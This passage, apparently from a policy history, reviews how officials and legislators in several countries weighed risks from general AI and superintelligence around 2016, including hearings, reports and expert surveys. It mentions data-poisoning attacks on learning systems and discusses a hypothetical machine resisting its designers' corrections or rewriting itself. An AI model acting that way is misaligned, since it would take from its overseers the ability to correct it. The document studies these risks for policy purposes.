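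At a conference held by The Cipher Brief, a national security news outlet, Matheny said that he had a limited "anxiety budget" and tried to spend it in proportion to the risks. He was optimistic about most long-term trends, such as life expectancy and literacy, and thought that only a few things could derail progress in the United States. He listed nuclear war, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and technologies, in biology and autonomous systems, whose capabilities people only vaguely understood.

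He was most specific about biology, where he thought the country was about five years behind. The 1918 influenza killed between 50 million and 100 million people, and its genome was freely available online. A technically sophisticated group with a few million dollars could make the virus from scratch. He thought the virus was in some ways worse than a hydrogen bomb because it makes copies of itself.

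Matheny gave no comparable account of how an autonomous system might cause a catastrophe. He could describe a past pandemic and the cost of recreating the virus, but the danger from very capable machines was still a matter of argument. An official with a fixed budget could reasonably put pandemics first even if he took both dangers seriously.

IARPA had also begun asking its programme managers about the risks of their own research. It asked whether they would regret inventing a technology if they could not be sure it would stay secret for ever, whether the technology had built-in safeguards to prevent an enemy who obtained it from using it against the United States, and whether misuse could be catastrophic. These questions are about leaks and theft. In 2018 Matheny gave a broader version, "If we succeed in building this, would we regret it?", which would also cover a machine that did harm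 without being leaked or stolen.

### Skynet and Flubber

Matheny addressed rogue machines at a public event recorded in the Belfer Center's *The Public Policy Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*. The moderator, former Pentagon chief of staff Eric Rosenbach, reminded him that Vladimir Putin had recently said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, that Musk had replied that competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war, and that Mark Zuckerberg had called Musk's doomsday talk irresponsible. Rosenbach asked Matheny who was right.

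Matheny asked for a fourth option. He said he worried less about Skynet and the Terminator than about "digital Flubber", a reference to a film comedy about a blob that causes chaos wherever it goes. He meant machines that do the wrong thing because their programmers specified the task wrongly or their sensors gave them bad data. His examples were trading algorithms and automated power grids that had already run out of control.

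IARPA's director repeated the comparison at an event on 7 March 2018, according to Nextgov's *This is Why the IARPA Director Doesn't Worry About Self-Aware Artificial Intelligence* (2018). This time he defined the problem as "really badly engineered systems" that were vulnerable to error or attack. He was much less concerned about "sentience and self-determination". He wanted machine-learning researchers to adopt the cynicism of computer-security specialists. Andrew Critch of MIRI had given the same advice in 2016, with superintelligent machines in mind.

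Nextgov wrote that Matheny saw poor design as a bigger existential threat than a vengeful machine overlord. Matheny does not call either one existential in the remarks it quotes.

Matheny's contrast is a good response to the *Terminator* films but not to Bostrom. Bostrom's paperclip factory is not vengeful and need not be conscious. Its designers specified its goal badly, which is also how Matheny described Flubber. But Bostrom also imagined a machine capable enough to resist its designers' attempts to correct the mistake, a possibility Matheny did not discuss at either event. His remark about not getting "too exotic" suggests he was leaving more distant dangers aside, but it does not show how likely he thought they were.

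Matheny was more alarmed about giving existing machines too much authority. At Harvard he described Perimeter, a Russian system designed to retaliate even if a nuclear strike destroyed the Kremlin. Its designers wanted to spare leaders from having to decide within minutes whether an attack was real. If ground sensors detected a nuclear attack, an automated process would launch the response. Matheny pointed out that a terrorist bomb, a faulty sensor or a computer error might set it off. In past nuclear false alarms, he said, a person had always looked at the data and concluded that it made no sense.

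Charlie Freifeld, an investment manager in the audience, then asked about a much more advanced AI that, in 10 or 15 years, might report a 73% probability that China would attack within a week and recommend attacking first. If officials asked how it knew, it would answer that it had run 100 trillion simulations, which no person could check. Matheny replied that governments had used forecasting models for decades without letting them make decisions, and that he found it hard to imagine American leaders handing over decisions about nuclear weapons. Rosenbach agreed, saying that policymakers already distrusted intelligence reports and would treat the computer's forecast as one piece of evidence among a hundred.

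This reply assumes that people will keep distrusting the machine. If its forecasts were right year after year, the distrust would probably fade, and a leader who ignored a correct warning would face serious blame. Neither man explained how officials could judge a recommendation they could not check.

### What IARPA paid for

IARPA funded research at more than 500 universities, companies and laboratories, and had no researchers of its own. Most of the work was unclassified, and the agency expected results in five to ten years. Much of its AI research was meant to help analysts cope with more data than they could read. In one programme, researchers trained software to detect disease outbreaks from signs such as mobile phones staying at home on a working day. In another, called Mercury, software searched intercepted communications for evidence that a country was mobilising its forces or that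 terrorists were planning an attack.

At Harvard, Matheny said that a large part of IARPA's spending on the reliability of machine learning went to protecting systems from human error and deliberate attack. One such attack is data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples a system learns from. He said hackers might release a lot of malicious software with a certain feature, wait for the defenders' program to learn to look for that feature, and then send the real attack without it.

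IARPA also funded systems that could explain their conclusions. Analysts would not act on a warning from Mercury unless they could see the evidence behind it. Matheny was willing to accept a 10% loss of performance in return for an explanation, mainly because analysts would not use a tool they didn't trust. An explanation might also have helped with Freifeld's problem.

All this was safety research of the kind JASON's scientists recommended, since it dealt with errors, deception and systems that nobody could inspect. None of the programmes Matheny described at these events was about controlling a machine more capable than its operators. One of them, MICrONS, might even have helped to bring such machines closer. Its researchers studied circuits in animal brains to find out how brains learn from so few examples. Matheny noted that a toddler doesn't need to see a thousand chairs to recognise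 one, whereas most machine-learning systems needed thousands of examples. Learning from few examples resembles transfer learning, which researchers had told the White House was a milestone on the way to General AI.

### A comparison with earlier weapons

In July 2017 Harvard's Belfer Center published *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, which Gregory Allen and Taniel Chan had written for Matheny. It runs to 132 pages and is mostly about how AI would change war, spying and the economy. Allen and Chan looked at how the US government had managed four earlier technologies that transformed national security (nuclear weapons, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology) and drew five lessons for AI:

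- Radical technologies make governments consider radical policies. The first atomic bombs, for example, led the United States to propose international control of atomic energy in 1946.
- Some arms races are unavoidable, but governments can manage them. In 1899 countries agreed to ban bombing from the air, and by the First World War they had abandoned the ban.
- Governments have to restrain commerce as well as promote it. After the Second World War, Britain let Rolls-Royce sell its Nene jet engine to the Soviet Union, which used a copy of it in fighters that fought Western aircraft in Korea.
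- Technology becomes safer when the government creates organisations dedicated to safety and gives them enough money, talented staff and authority.
- A country's interests change with the technology. The United States developed biological weapons aggressively, then gave them up as they became cheaper and simpler, since cheap weapons would help its weaker enemies most.

They thought it was probably impossible to prevent wider military use of AI, which they said would be "as irresistible as aircraft" to armies and spies (Washington Times, 2017). The future weapons they described included small robots that could enter a target's home and inject poison, and a cheap drone with the range of a Canada goose. They asked how an aircraft carrier's escorts would respond to millions of such drones carrying explosives.

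The four earlier technologies are useful guides to arms races, theft and accidents. They are less useful for superintelligence because aircraft and bombs do not make plans, so a government can mostly control them by controlling the people who own them. Biotechnology is a closer parallel because a virus can spread after people lose control of it, but a virus does not look for ways around its containment.

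Allen and Chan made 11 recommendations for keeping America's technological lead, supporting peaceful uses of AI and reducing the risk of catastrophe. They wanted the Pentagon to hold war games about AI, invest more in the technology and develop "counter-AI" capabilities for both attack and defence. They also wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to set up organisations dedicated to AI safety, and DARPA to fund research on fail-safe systems. The safety organisations would have partly addressed Weinbaum's complaint that nobody was responsible.

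Allen and Chan addressed superintelligence in a single sentence, writing that "speculative but plausible hypotheses" suggested that General AI, and superintelligence in particular, posed a "potentially existential threat to humanity". The sentence is cautiously worded and gives no probability or date. But by calling the hypotheses plausible, Allen and Chan disagreed with JASON's scientists, who had dismissed such claims six months earlier.

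Matheny's decision to commission the study shows that an intelligence official was willing to pay attention to work that openly discussed the possible threat. It does not mean that he or any agency accepted the study's conclusions, so the disagreement is not evidence that the intelligence agencies took the threat more seriously than the Pentagon did.

The Washington Times made the threat sound more official and more central than it was. Its report began by saying that AI "ultimately could destroy humanity", according to a "government-sponsored study", but the study was mainly about military and intelligence advantage. The newspaper also mistook AlphaGo for a South Korean program.

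Nextgov's *Now Is the Time to Think About How Artificial Intelligence Will Change* (2017) gave a better idea of the study's subject. It emphasised war games, investment and competition with China, and noted that AI was far from being conscious or replacing soldiers. It also reported on Allen's question-and-answer session on Reddit, and concluded from it that the White House had yet to address the military implications of AI.

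### The Office of Net Assessment

Allen and Chan thought officials were neglecting AI's long-term effects on national security. They named one exception, a summer 2016 study of AI by the Office of Net Assessment, a small Pentagon office that compares the United States with its rivals over decades.

The clearest public evidence of the study's influence is *National Power After AI* (Daniels and Chang, 2021). Matthew Daniels, who had chaired the study, was by then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. He and Chang wrote that their work had "benefitted directly" from the study. They did not say which ideas came from 2016, and some of their evidence must be newer, such as the finding that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. The paper is therefore only a rough guide to what the planners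 had concluded.

Daniels and Chang objected to treating AI as a race to make existing forces 10% faster or stronger. They argued that a major invention can change what makes a country powerful in the first place, and they described three ways in which this happens:

1. It creates new sources of power. Uranium had little military value before nuclear weapons. With AI, the new sources would include computing power, data, skilled researchers and organisations able to use them.
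2. It makes existing advantages more or less important. Ballistic missiles reduced the protection that an ocean gave. AI that needs a great deal of data might favour authoritarian states, which already watch their own populations closely.
3. It changes what countries try to do. Before the Industrial Revolution, conquering land was one of the main ways to become richer. Afterwards, a state could also grow rich by using machines to produce more.

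Daniels and Chang expected machines to take over more and more human mental work over several decades, with effects that might eventually rival those of the Industrial Revolution. This was a bigger change than most of the Pentagon's advisers had considered in 2016. But they were still writing about competition between states, especially the United States and China, and how governments would use the machines, rather than Bostrom's worry about what the machines themselves might do.

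On safety, Daniels and Chang agreed with much of what JASON had told the Pentagon about deep learning. They also used the computer scientist Michael Jordan's comparison of people building large AI systems to people who built bridges before civil engineering existed. Some of those bridges fell, and nobody knew in advance which ones would.

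## What did parliaments and other governments do?

In 2016, legislators in London, Brussels and Washington discussed machines that might surpass people, but they gave more attention to jobs, liability and foreign competition. The gravest language was in a draft European Parliament report, which mentioned "the survival of the species". In the House of Commons, MPs asked one of Bostrom's colleagues how anyone could tell whether a learning machine was doing what it should. In the Netherlands, researchers funded by the defence ministry considered what AGI and superintelligence would mean for a small country's armed forces.

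### The Commons inquiry

According to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), British MPs asked the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its policy on AI, and the government could not produce one. The committee then opened its own inquiry in March 2016. It received 67 written submissions, heard 12 witnesses and visited DeepMind in London.

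Nicola Blackwood, who chaired the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, opened the first hearing on 24 May with Musk's remark that developing AI was like "summoning the demon". Nick Jennings, a computer scientist representing a Royal Society working group, replied that narrow AI was already in everyday use but that general AI was "an extremely long way away" (*Oral evidence*, 2016).

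Jennings still thought the government should talk to the public about it early, though his concern was public understanding rather than control of the machines. He considered the Warnock Commission and the fertilisation authority that followed it a good model for handling a controversial science, and thought the people in charge of genetically modified crops had not involved the public soon enough.

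Jim Dowd, a Labour MP, asked whether people feared that they were creating something they might not be able to control. Philip Nelson, who chaired the UK's research councils, said that regulation and proper testing should put such fears to rest, and mentioned trials in California in which driverless cars had fewer accidents than ordinary ones. Dowd objected that there had to be a firmer basis than the claim that a mediocre driver is better than a bad one.

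He then asked how engineers could check software that keeps learning. Jennings said engineers can prove that software that stays the same will do certain things and not others, if someone pays for the work. He said scientists did not yet know how to do this in general for software that adapts. JASON's scientists told the Pentagon much the same eight months later.

Dowd also wondered whether engineers could build in something like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put preventing harm to people first. Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, pointed out that Asimov's stories explore how those laws break down. Blackwood soon moved the discussion away from what she called "the apocalyptic abyss".

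### Cotton-Barratt's evidence

Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute gave evidence next, alongside Richard Moyes of Article 36, an organisation that wanted international rules on autonomous weapons. Moyes told the MPs that he had no idea how general intelligence would develop and that weapons were largely a separate issue.

Blackwood asked Cotton-Barratt how close general-purpose machines were. Cotton-Barratt said it was very hard to be confident, and relied on surveys of AI researchers. The average expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by sometime between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance of arriving in the 2020s. Cotton-Barratt admitted that people who choose to work on AI may be too optimistic about it, but said they knew the technology better than outsiders.

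He asked the MPs to write near-term rules that would still work if machines became far more capable, because arrangements tend to persist once in place. He thought it would be premature for them to settle the long-term questions. One principle he suggested was that a machine might make small decisions alone but should consult a person about larger plans.

Cotton-Barratt's advice differs from the White House view that governments would want almost the same policies whether or not they were worried about superintelligence. For example, a government might let a machine act alone whenever it had a better safety record than people. That rule might work well for cars, but it would be a poor one for a system that could make plans affecting a whole country, because a good record on small decisions is weak evidence about large ones. On Cotton-Barratt's approach, an official who took the long-term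 possibility of such a system seriously might write the rule for cars differently.

Blackwood also asked him whether there was so little research on verifying learning systems because it was too early or because too few people were doing it. He said it was mostly because too few people were doing it. He accepted that it would be too early for most technologies, because researchers learn more once they have something to study, but said AI's effects could be so extreme that it was worth designing ahead.

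Another MP, Chris Green, asked how designers could align a machine's values with human moral codes. Cotton-Barratt said that researchers were still working out which questions to ask. At the end of the session he told the committee that reasonable people disagreed about whether making machines act in line with human interests would be easy or hard, and that nobody should assume it would be easy. He wanted the government to support academic research on the question or study it internally.

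A MIRI newsletter fairly summarized this evidence as being about the need for robust and transparent AI systems. Cotton-Barratt explained why machines get harder to supervise as they become more capable but, like Beckstead and Ord in 2014, he did not explain why a machine might resist correction.

### What the MPs recommended

The committee published its report on 12 October 2016, the same date as the White House report. The MPs wrote in the introduction that nobody had yet developed general AI and that people disagreed about when it might arrive and whether it was possible. They then quoted an article by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek, who thought that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake ever". The MPs did not comment on the quotation, so it is unclear whether they agreed.

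In the summary of their findings, they asked for continuing attention to bias in AI systems, the transparency of decisions, and methods of verifying that the technology works as intended and does not behave unpredictably. Dowd and others had pressed the witnesses on verification, which matters for both weak and powerful systems.

The MPs' main proposal was a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which would identify principles for developing and using AI, advise the government and encourage public debate. This was more than Cotton-Barratt had asked for. When the MP Matt Warman asked him whether AI needed its own ethics council, he said that the one the government was planning for data science was probably enough for now. But the MPs may have taken another idea from him. He had told them that Britain had "the intellectual leadership" in studying AI's long-term effects, referring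 to research on very capable machines at places such as his own institute. They wrote that the country was well placed to provide "global intellectual leadership" on the implications of AI in general.

The MPs spent much of the rest of the report criticising the government for not having a strategy. In March 2015 it had promised a leadership council for robotics, but it had not set one up, and the MPs wanted it to do so immediately. When the report came out, Tania Mathias, the interim chair, played down the more distant possibilities. In WiredGov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016), she said AI had some way to go before it resembled the robots in *Star Wars*, and that current systems had narrow roles such as voice recognition.

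A select committee cannot make ministers accept its advice. The government formally responded on 16 January 2017, according to the UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* page. The page also lists a letter about the proposed commission from the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science.

### The European Parliament's warning

In the European Parliament, the subject came up in a project about civil law. The Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group in 2015 to consider legal and ethical rules for robots, according to the Parliament's study *European civil law rules in robotics*. Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg member of the Socialists and Democrats group, was responsible for the resulting *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules*, dated 31 May 2016.

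One of the draft's recitals, the opening statements that give the reasons for a resolution, described superintelligence without using the word. It raised the possibility that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades". If people did not prepare, it said, this could challenge "humanity's capacity to control its own creation", and perhaps also humanity's ability to decide its own future and ensure the survival of the species.

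Delvaux's draft was more direct about the danger than the White House report, but neither explained why people might lose control of AI.

Members soon proposed softer wording. One amendment would have replaced "within the space of a few decades" with "in a long-term perspective". Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's work, lists it in *Activities of Mady Delvaux related to 2015/2103(INL)*, so Delvaux was probably revising her own text. Another amendment on Parltrack, from October 2016, would have changed "if not prepared for" to "if not closely monitored" and put the danger "at some future point".

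Moving from preparing to monitoring is a substantial change, because a government that monitors waits for signs that the machines are coming instead of paying for work on the problem before they exist. Waiting for signs was roughly Obama's plan. However, these were proposals by individual members and don't show what the Parliament finally adopted.

The committee sent its *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (European Parliament, 2017) to the full Parliament on 27 January 2017. Members debated it on 15 February and adopted a resolution the next day. Kalogeraki's summary of the debate, in *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), reports that speakers emphasised employment and liability. Delvaux felt she had to make clear that robots are not human beings and that nobody was proposing to treat them as such.

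In the resolution, the European Parliament asked for a European agency to give public bodies technical, ethical and regulatory expertise, according to its official summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*. The Parliament acted under a treaty article that lets it ask the European Commission to propose laws, but not propose them itself. A recital has even less force than such a request, because it only gives a reason.

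### "When Skynet goes online"

The US Senate held its hearing on 30 November 2016, seven weeks after the White House report. Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, chaired the Subcommittee on Space, Science and Competitiveness and called the session the first congressional hearing on AI. His opening statement is in his office's *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*. He said many people thought no other technology would shape the world more over the next 50 years. He emphasised the danger that the United States might lose its lead to China, Russia or another foreign government.

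Cruz had invited five witnesses, but a same-day account by the Computing Research Association, CRA's *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016), lists only four:

- Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had signed the open letter of January 2015;
- Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon, who had advised the White House on testing;
- Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI;
- Steve Chien, who worked on autonomous spacecraft at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

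The fifth, a specialist in genomic medicine, does not appear in press reports of the hearing either.

Cruz asked how concerned people should be about the general prospects of AI, then rephrased the question: "does anyone know when Skynet goes online?" (Route Fifty, 2016). He also asked whether Musk was right to talk of summoning a demon. The witnesses agreed there was no imminent threat. Moore called existing systems "idiot savants" that could search very well, but only where people told them to look. Horvitz said nothing like Skynet was close to possible.

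According to CRA, though, they all agreed that it was time to start thinking about the dangers, and Horvitz said it was useful to imagine bad outcomes in order to prevent them. He wanted people to work on basic questions such as how to stop systems from changing their own programming.

Only Brockman gave a date for general AI. The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016) quoted him as saying it could be "ten to a hundred years away". He thought it was more important to answer the questions that people could answer now. Obama's advisers thought general AI was very unlikely within 20 years. Brockman's range starts at ten years, but he gave no probabilities, so he may have agreed with them.

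The written statements are more informative than the exchange about Skynet. Brockman told the senators in *Statement of Greg Brockman* that AI was "moving from an era of narrow AI systems to general ones". He used "general" to mean that a system had several abilities, could solve many tasks and could improvise when it ran into trouble. This is a much lower standard than matching people at everything, and a senator could easily have missed the difference. He wanted the government to monitor the field, forecast its progress and sponsor contests that measure what machines can do.

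Brockman used a series of driverless car contests run by DARPA to show that contests encourage research. In 2004 the best car covered only seven miles of a 150-mile desert race. Three years later, six of the 11 teams in an urban contest finished the course. The results also show that a technology can improve quickly with little warning, since anyone judging driverless cars by the 2004 race would have been badly wrong by 2007.

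Brockman asked the government and industry to consider safety early, and compared AI with the internet, whose designers had added security as an afterthought. He did not mention superintelligence or extinction in his statement, though he named Musk as one of OpenAI's two chairmen. At the hearing, he said the biggest risk was losing the openness of AI research.

Horvitz's *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) came closer to Bostrom's concerns. He wrote that some people feared smart systems might alter "their own operating parameters and machinery", and treated this as a subject for research, along with attacks and unforeseen side effects. He also thought it important that the values guiding autonomous systems match those of people and society.

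Several of the methods Horvitz recommended came from engineering. Engineers can monitor a system and guarantee that it will operate safely, with some agreed probability of failure, as long as their assumptions about the world hold. This is a demanding condition, and Horvitz warned that systems that work in a laboratory meet "unknown unknowns" outside it. The guarantee would be even harder to give for a machine that rewrites itself, because the engineers would also have to make assumptions about what the machine might become.

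The subcommittee had met to learn about AI, not to vote on a bill. Most of the hearing was about money and staff. Moore said the "talent war" kept him awake at night, because companies were hiring away the researchers that universities and government needed. Witnesses repeatedly told the senators that they should spend more on basic research.

### A Dutch study for smaller armed forces

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense* (De Spiegeleire, Maas and Sweijs, 2017) treated superintelligence as a matter for defence planning, which the Pentagon's advisers had not done. The three worked at the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a research organisation. The Dutch defence ministry supported the programme that produced the study, but the views were the authors' own.

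The paper considered narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence separately. It reported that most experts expected AGI by the middle of the century and superintelligence fairly soon afterwards, and noted that this was within the period that defence ministries already plan for.

They then divided defence into four layers, from the armed forces at the centre to a wide network of outside partners, and suggested what a small or medium-sized country should do in each:

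| Layer of defence | Narrow AI | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Armed forces | Watch the leading countries and buy when it makes sense | Review whether the present force structure is robust |
| Defence ministry | Identify short-term challenges and opportunities | Identify long-term challenges and opportunities |
| All government security bodies | Identify short-term challenges and opportunities | Identify long-term challenges and opportunities |
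| Wider network of partners | Explore new niches | Explore new niches |

For superintelligence, they proposed a dialogue with everyone involved and, in the outermost layer, a "fundamental rethink of defense".

The most practical advice was about narrow AI in weapons. De Spiegeleire and his co-authors expected the United States and China to spend so heavily on it that a small country could not keep up. They thought buying the results would usually be cheaper than competing, and that a country like the Netherlands would get better value by working with civilian companies and researchers.

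They also took a much longer view. Intelligence had taken humans to the top of the food chain, they wrote, and had helped cleverer groups defeat others. Machines with equal or greater intelligence might therefore "once again upset the balance of power". The point about the food chain is close to an argument for existential risk, since the animals that humans overtook did badly out of it. But the authors mostly used the point about competition between groups of people, and considered how states could benefit. The phrase "existential challenges and opportunities" in their table seems to refer to the future of defence organisations at least as much as to human survival.

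### Similar forecasts, different conclusions

These bodies heard broadly similar forecasts. Cotton-Barratt's surveys pointed to the 2040s, Delvaux's draft mentioned a few decades, and the Dutch researchers wrote of mid-century. They disagreed about how to respond. White House officials had treated a similar timescale as a reason to largely set the subject aside. For the Dutch, AGI by mid-century fell within the planning period, because armed forces keep ships and aircraft in service for decades. Cotton-Barratt thought research on control might need all the time available.

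National advantage came up more often than loss of control. Cruz worried about China and Russia. Nelson told the MPs that South Korea had been spending $100 million a year on robotics for about a decade, and that he was concerned about keeping pace. The Dutch researchers assumed their country would lose a spending race and looked for a cheaper way to benefit. All of them wanted their countries to get more out of AI, which gave them a reason to support research on reliability but no reason to ask whether anyone should build AGI.

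The people who discussed superintelligence most seriously had the least power to act on it. Cotton-Barratt was a witness, Delvaux's strongest wording was in a draft, and the Dutch ministry had not endorsed the study it helped to fund. The Commons committee, as an elected body, could state its own position. It proposed a permanent commission, but it quoted Hawking and his co-authors on highly intelligent machines instead of making the argument itself.

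## Were the officials' reasons for setting the risk aside sound?

Some of the officials' reasons were sound. In 2016 they had good evidence that General AI was probably decades away, but much weaker evidence for Holdren and Smith's claim that it was "very unlikely" within 20 years. JASON's scientists underestimated deep learning when they expected it to affect AGI only modestly. Nobody checked the White House's claim that almost the same policies would suit a government whether or not the fears were justified.

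A wrong forecast is a different mistake from a wrong policy. A homeowner who cancels fire insurance because fires are rare has made a poor decision, even if the forecast is correct and the house never burns. If General AI arrived in 2030, that would not show that officials were careless, as long as the evidence they had in 2016 pointed to a later date.

### What AI researchers expected

White House officials cited a survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom. Beckstead and Ord had already given the British government its figures for the most-cited researchers, and the full results are in Müller and Bostrom (2016), *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013 the two philosophers approached 549 people in four groups, and 170 replied. They asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine able to do most jobs no worse than an ordinary person, assuming no major disruption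 to science. These were the median answers:

| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

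The medians don't show how widely people disagreed. The average date for a 50% chance was 2081, four decades after the median, because some people chose dates centuries away. Another 28 people thought the chance would never reach 90%.

Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts. The largest group had attended a conference on AGI, a field that mainly attracts people who think general intelligence is achievable. That group gave the earliest median date for a 50% chance, while the median in each of the other groups was 2048 or 2050. Müller and Bostrom, who ran the survey, had also organised or hosted the conferences that supplied two of the groups.

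Oren Etzioni, who told the White House's Seattle workshop that there was ample time to deal with AGI, suspected a similar bias. In March 2016 he put a question to 193 fellows of the main American AI society, as he explained in MIT Technology Review (2016). He asked when "we will achieve Superintelligence", using Bostrom's definition, and 80 replied. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, a summary by a group that studies AI forecasts, gives the results:

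- in the next 10 years: 0%;
- in 10 to 25 years: 7.5%;
- in more than 25 years: 67.5%;
- never: 25%.

Etzioni's question gave people no way to express uncertainty. A researcher who saw a 30% chance of superintelligence within 25 years and one who saw a 1% chance would both have chosen "more than 25 years". The difference between those estimates is important for a government deciding whether to prepare.

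A much larger survey began in May 2016, the month of the first White House workshop. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 responded. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061. This standard is harder to meet than Müller and Bostrom's, which probably explains part of the difference in dates. Walsh asked a wider range of specialists almost the same question and got medians of 2061 from AI experts and 2065 from roboticists.

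These numbers are much less reliable than they look, because they varied with the wording of the question and with who answered it. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every task, respondents put a 50% chance 45 years away. Respondents asked about automating every occupation, which is nearly the same event, put it 122 years away. Those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to surpass people in 30 years, compared with 74 for those who had studied in North America. American officials who asked American colleagues would probably have heard the longer estimates.

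Researchers also seemed unaware of how much they disagreed. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, more than half guessed that their own forecast differed "not much" from a typical colleague's. This may help explain why White House officials left their workshops with the impression that researchers agreed.

### "At least decades"

Officials wrote that General AI "will not be achieved for at least decades", a line that Slator, a news outlet covering the translation industry, quoted in its report. On the shortest reading, "decades" means two:

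2016 + 20 = 2036

Holdren and Smith's forecast about the next 20 years extends to 2036, about ten years from now. Nobody has yet built a system that experts generally accept as General AI. Many forecasters now expect one by 2036, though others still expect it well after that.

The surveys also give a rough idea of how confident officials should have been in 2016. Each one supplies a year for a 10% chance and a year for a 50% chance, and a straight line between the two gives an estimate for 2036. For Grace and colleagues, the calculation is:

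10% + 40% × (2036 − 2025) ÷ (2061 − 2025) ≈ 22%

| Survey | 10% chance | 50% chance | Estimate for 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, everyone | 2022 | 2040 | 41% |
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited researchers | 2024 | 2050 | 28% |
| Grace and colleagues | 2025 | 2061 | 22% |

This is crude, since real forecasts don't follow straight lines. Müller and Bostrom also asked about a weaker machine than the White House's General AI, while Grace and colleagues asked about a stronger one, which also had to do physical work and cost less than human workers. But even the lowest estimate is more than one in five, which is hard to describe as "very unlikely". Officials could not have known the results of Grace and colleagues' larger survey, which came out in May 2017, but they had cited Müller and Bostrom's.

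The officials had a good reason to lean towards later dates. AI researchers have a long record of predicting success too early, and Müller and Bostrom noted that forecasts tend to cluster around "25 years or so" no matter when people are asked. But experts have also predicted success too late. According to CNA, an American research organisation, most had thought a victory like AlphaGo's was still 15 to 20 years away. Errors in both directions are a reason to give a wide range of dates.

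A better summary of expert opinion was available before the White House began its work. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) reported that leading AI scientists strongly expected human-level machines this century but thought it very difficult to predict when. Officials repeated the long timescale but left out much of the uncertainty.

Expert opinion changed little over the next few years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) presents a survey from late 2019, in which researchers as a whole gave a 50% chance of human-level machines by 2060. Among a small group who had also answered in 2016, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, though the change was not statistically significant. But forecasts for several nearer milestones had moved earlier. The forecast for human-level machines would have given an official who reviewed the question in 2019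 no reason to change course, and the official might have missed the signs of faster progress in the nearer forecasts.

In 2016 researchers expected AI to reach one of those nearer milestones, writing high-school essays, by 2026, but language models did so several years before that date. This suggests that the researchers underestimated progress in language, though it doesn't show that the forecast for General AI will be wrong in the same way.

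### The Stanford panel

JASON relied heavily on *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), the first report in a planned series from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. Its 17-member panel included Etzioni, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, and specialists in law and economics. They found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". They wrote that nobody had built a machine with lasting goals of its own or was likely to in the near future.

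The word "imminent" limited the panel's finding. The study's organisers had asked how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030, and a finding about the next 14 years can't show that a machine built in 2045 would be safe. JASON quoted the panel's reference to 2030 along with the finding, so careful readers could at least see this limit. The panel considered eight subjects, including transport, health care and entertainment, but the organisers had excluded military uses, which made the study a strange authority for a report to the Pentagon.

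Even some of the people most worried about superintelligence accepted this finding. Russell wrote that he agreed there was no imminent threat, according to a press article reposted by Gotcha!, though he questioned whether the panel was too optimistic overall. Max Tegmark objected to the study's stronger claim that a race of superhuman robots was probably not even possible. He called the claim controversial and said some AI researchers considered it too pessimistic about what the technology could do.

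The panel's finding supports the view that officials did not face an emergency in 2016, but not JASON's stronger claim that most computer scientists saw claims of existential threats as "at best uninformed".

The surveys are better evidence on that point, and they suggest a more divided profession. Müller and Bostrom asked about the long-term effect of human-level machines on humanity. The mean estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe was 18% among all respondents and 8% among the most-cited researchers. A few very worried people could have raised both figures. Grace and colleagues reported medians, which are less sensitive to extreme answers: 25% for a good outcome, 20% for an extremely good one, 10% for a bad one and 5% for an extremely bad one, such as human extinction. In the same survey, 48% of researchers wanted society to give more priority to reducing the risks of AI,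 while 12% wanted it to give less.

A writer on the blog Slate Star Codex pointed to another result from the same survey. About 70% of respondents thought Russell had a reasonable point in arguing that AI systems would probably have dangerously wrong goals unless researchers did a great deal of work on the problem. The writer saw a discrepancy between such answers and how little concern most researchers showed.

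The worry also predated the recent attention from celebrities. In the early 1970s the computer scientist Donald Michie asked 67 British and American colleagues working in or near machine intelligence about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it "negligible", and most of the others called it "substantial", according to his brief account, which Müller and Bostrom repeat.

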